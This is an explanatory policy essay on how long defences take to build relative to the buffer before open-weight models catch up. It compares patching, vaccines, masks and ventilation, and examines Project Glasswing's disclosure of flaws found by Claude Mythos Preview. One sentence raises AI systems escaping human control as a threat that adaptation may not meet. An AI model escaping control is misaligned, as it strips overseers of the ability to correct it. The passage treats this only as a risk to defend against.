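A defence can stop the first attackers only if it is finished before they get the capability. Let T be the time needed to build and install the defence, B the length of the buffer, and W any warning that defenders have before the capability first appears. The defence is ready in time if:

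T ≤ B + W

With open-weight models about four months behind, B is roughly 120 days.

Patching software can fit into that time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by its Mythos Preview model took two weeks on average to patch, although that average presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed. By convention, whoever finds a flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch, which brings the total to about 59 days.

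Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial on 2 December, 326 days later. That was exceptionally fast, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from sequence to authorised vaccine to 100 days.

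Protective equipment is simple to make, but a pandemic requires enormous amounts of it. Early in 2020, American health officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion respirator masks in a severe pandemic. By March, the manufacturer 3M had doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million a month. At that rate, 3M would make about 400 million masks during a four-month delay and would need almost three years to make 3.5 billion. Other companies would add to the supply, but the United States would be competing for it with other countries.

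A portable air filter takes minutes to set up, but replacing a building's ventilation is a construction project. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41 per cent of school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half their schools. In March 2021 Congress gave schools $122 billion, which they could spend on ventilation among other things, with until September 2024 to commit it. That deadline is at best a rough guide to how long ventilation upgrades take, since the money also paid for teachers and tutoring.

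| Defence | Time needed (T) | Warning needed with a 120-day buffer (W) |
|---|---|---|
| **Patching a flaw, with time for users to install it** | 59 days | None |
| **Covid-19 vaccine, up to first authorisation** | 326 days | About 7 months |
| **3.5 billion masks at 3M's rate** | 35 months | About 31 months |
| **School ventilation, judged by the funding deadline** | 42 months | About 38 months |

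Software companies can use a delay to fix flaws before anyone attacks them, but even with years of warning, scientists can't finish a vaccine until they know which virus they are fighting. Health agencies can still use the time to build vaccine factories, test drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpile masks. Masks and clean air are especially useful because they protect against airborne microbes that nobody has identified. To have these defences ready in time, governments have to start well before a dangerous AI model appears. If none ever does, the defences will still be useful in natural outbreaks.

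### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. To create a buffer, it withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. Some sceptics dismissed talk of a model too dangerous to release as marketing, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). OpenAI later took a narrower approach with GPT-6 Astra, restricting the model's strongest cyber functions.

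Companies that could fix their own code made quick progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed in total.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to its public tally (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would have needed nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic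 had reported no more. Only 12 per cent of the reported flaws had a known patch almost seven months after the launch, well beyond a four-month buffer.

Maintainers seem to have put serious flaws first. By May they had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws and 6 per cent of all flaws. The true figures may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports an even lower count, with only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's records. That comparison may exaggerate the failure, because many of the findings may not be real flaws if they are what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls "candidates", suspected flaws that nobody has checked. But VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September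 and recorded only 15 more fixes, which suggests that faster discovery alone does little for defenders.

People have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also covers VulnCheck's criticisms.

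Most organisations had no access to the model. The first partners named in Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) were mostly large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the original group had underrepresented power, water and health care. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access by then, well under 1 per cent of that number.

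Everyone else had to wait for patches and then install them. IT Brew reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that security teams would probably be overwhelmed. Limited release can leave slow organisations worse off for a while, because a published patch helps attackers work out what the flaw was. Of the 442 flaws in public catalogues that Anthropic was credited with finding, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. That is encouraging, but attackers may have had easier ways in.

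In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had already shown comparable gains in April. But the open-weight model Kimi K3, published in late July, still lagged far behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders may therefore have had longer than the usual four months to prepare for the most advanced hacking skills.

### Resilience and its limits

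In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, before they take extraordinary powers over AI. They consider a power more extraordinary the more it targets harms that have not happened, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept some milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, which can give defenders more time.

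Kapoor and Narayanan think prevention is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. They also expect restrictions to grow. A government that was serious about stopping the spread would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and limit access to capable hosted models. It would then face the same demands with the next dual-use technology.

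Their main precedent is automated software testing. For years, free programs called fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made fuzzers a standard tool. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a skilled person usually has to work out how to exploit a crash that a fuzzer finds, whereas Mythos Preview can also write the attack. The new models save attackers more work than fuzzers did, while defenders still have to review and install every patch.

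Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition, and they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have little capacity to defend themselves. They suspect that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Pan and Cheng suggest one source of money, a tax on AI products whose revenue could pay for extra efforts against weapons of mass destruction. Developers could offset part of their burden by funding such work or building tools for it.

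Some attacks, however, may never have an adequate defence. Bostrom thinks destruction could keep its advantage over defence even once technology is fully developed, and that there may never be a good defence against nuclear explosions. If so, a buffer only postpones the disaster. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and that several threats could arrive at once. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

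A contagious engineered pathogen is the clearest case where resilience may not be enough, because the defences take years to build and one release could kill millions. The case for lasting restrictions is therefore stronger in biology, but they don't have to cover everyone. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Long restrictions are harder to justify for hacking, since developers can patch many flaws within weeks if they have the staff. Open-source maintainers already have thousands of reports to work through, so paying people to review them and write patches would probably do more good than another few months of delay.
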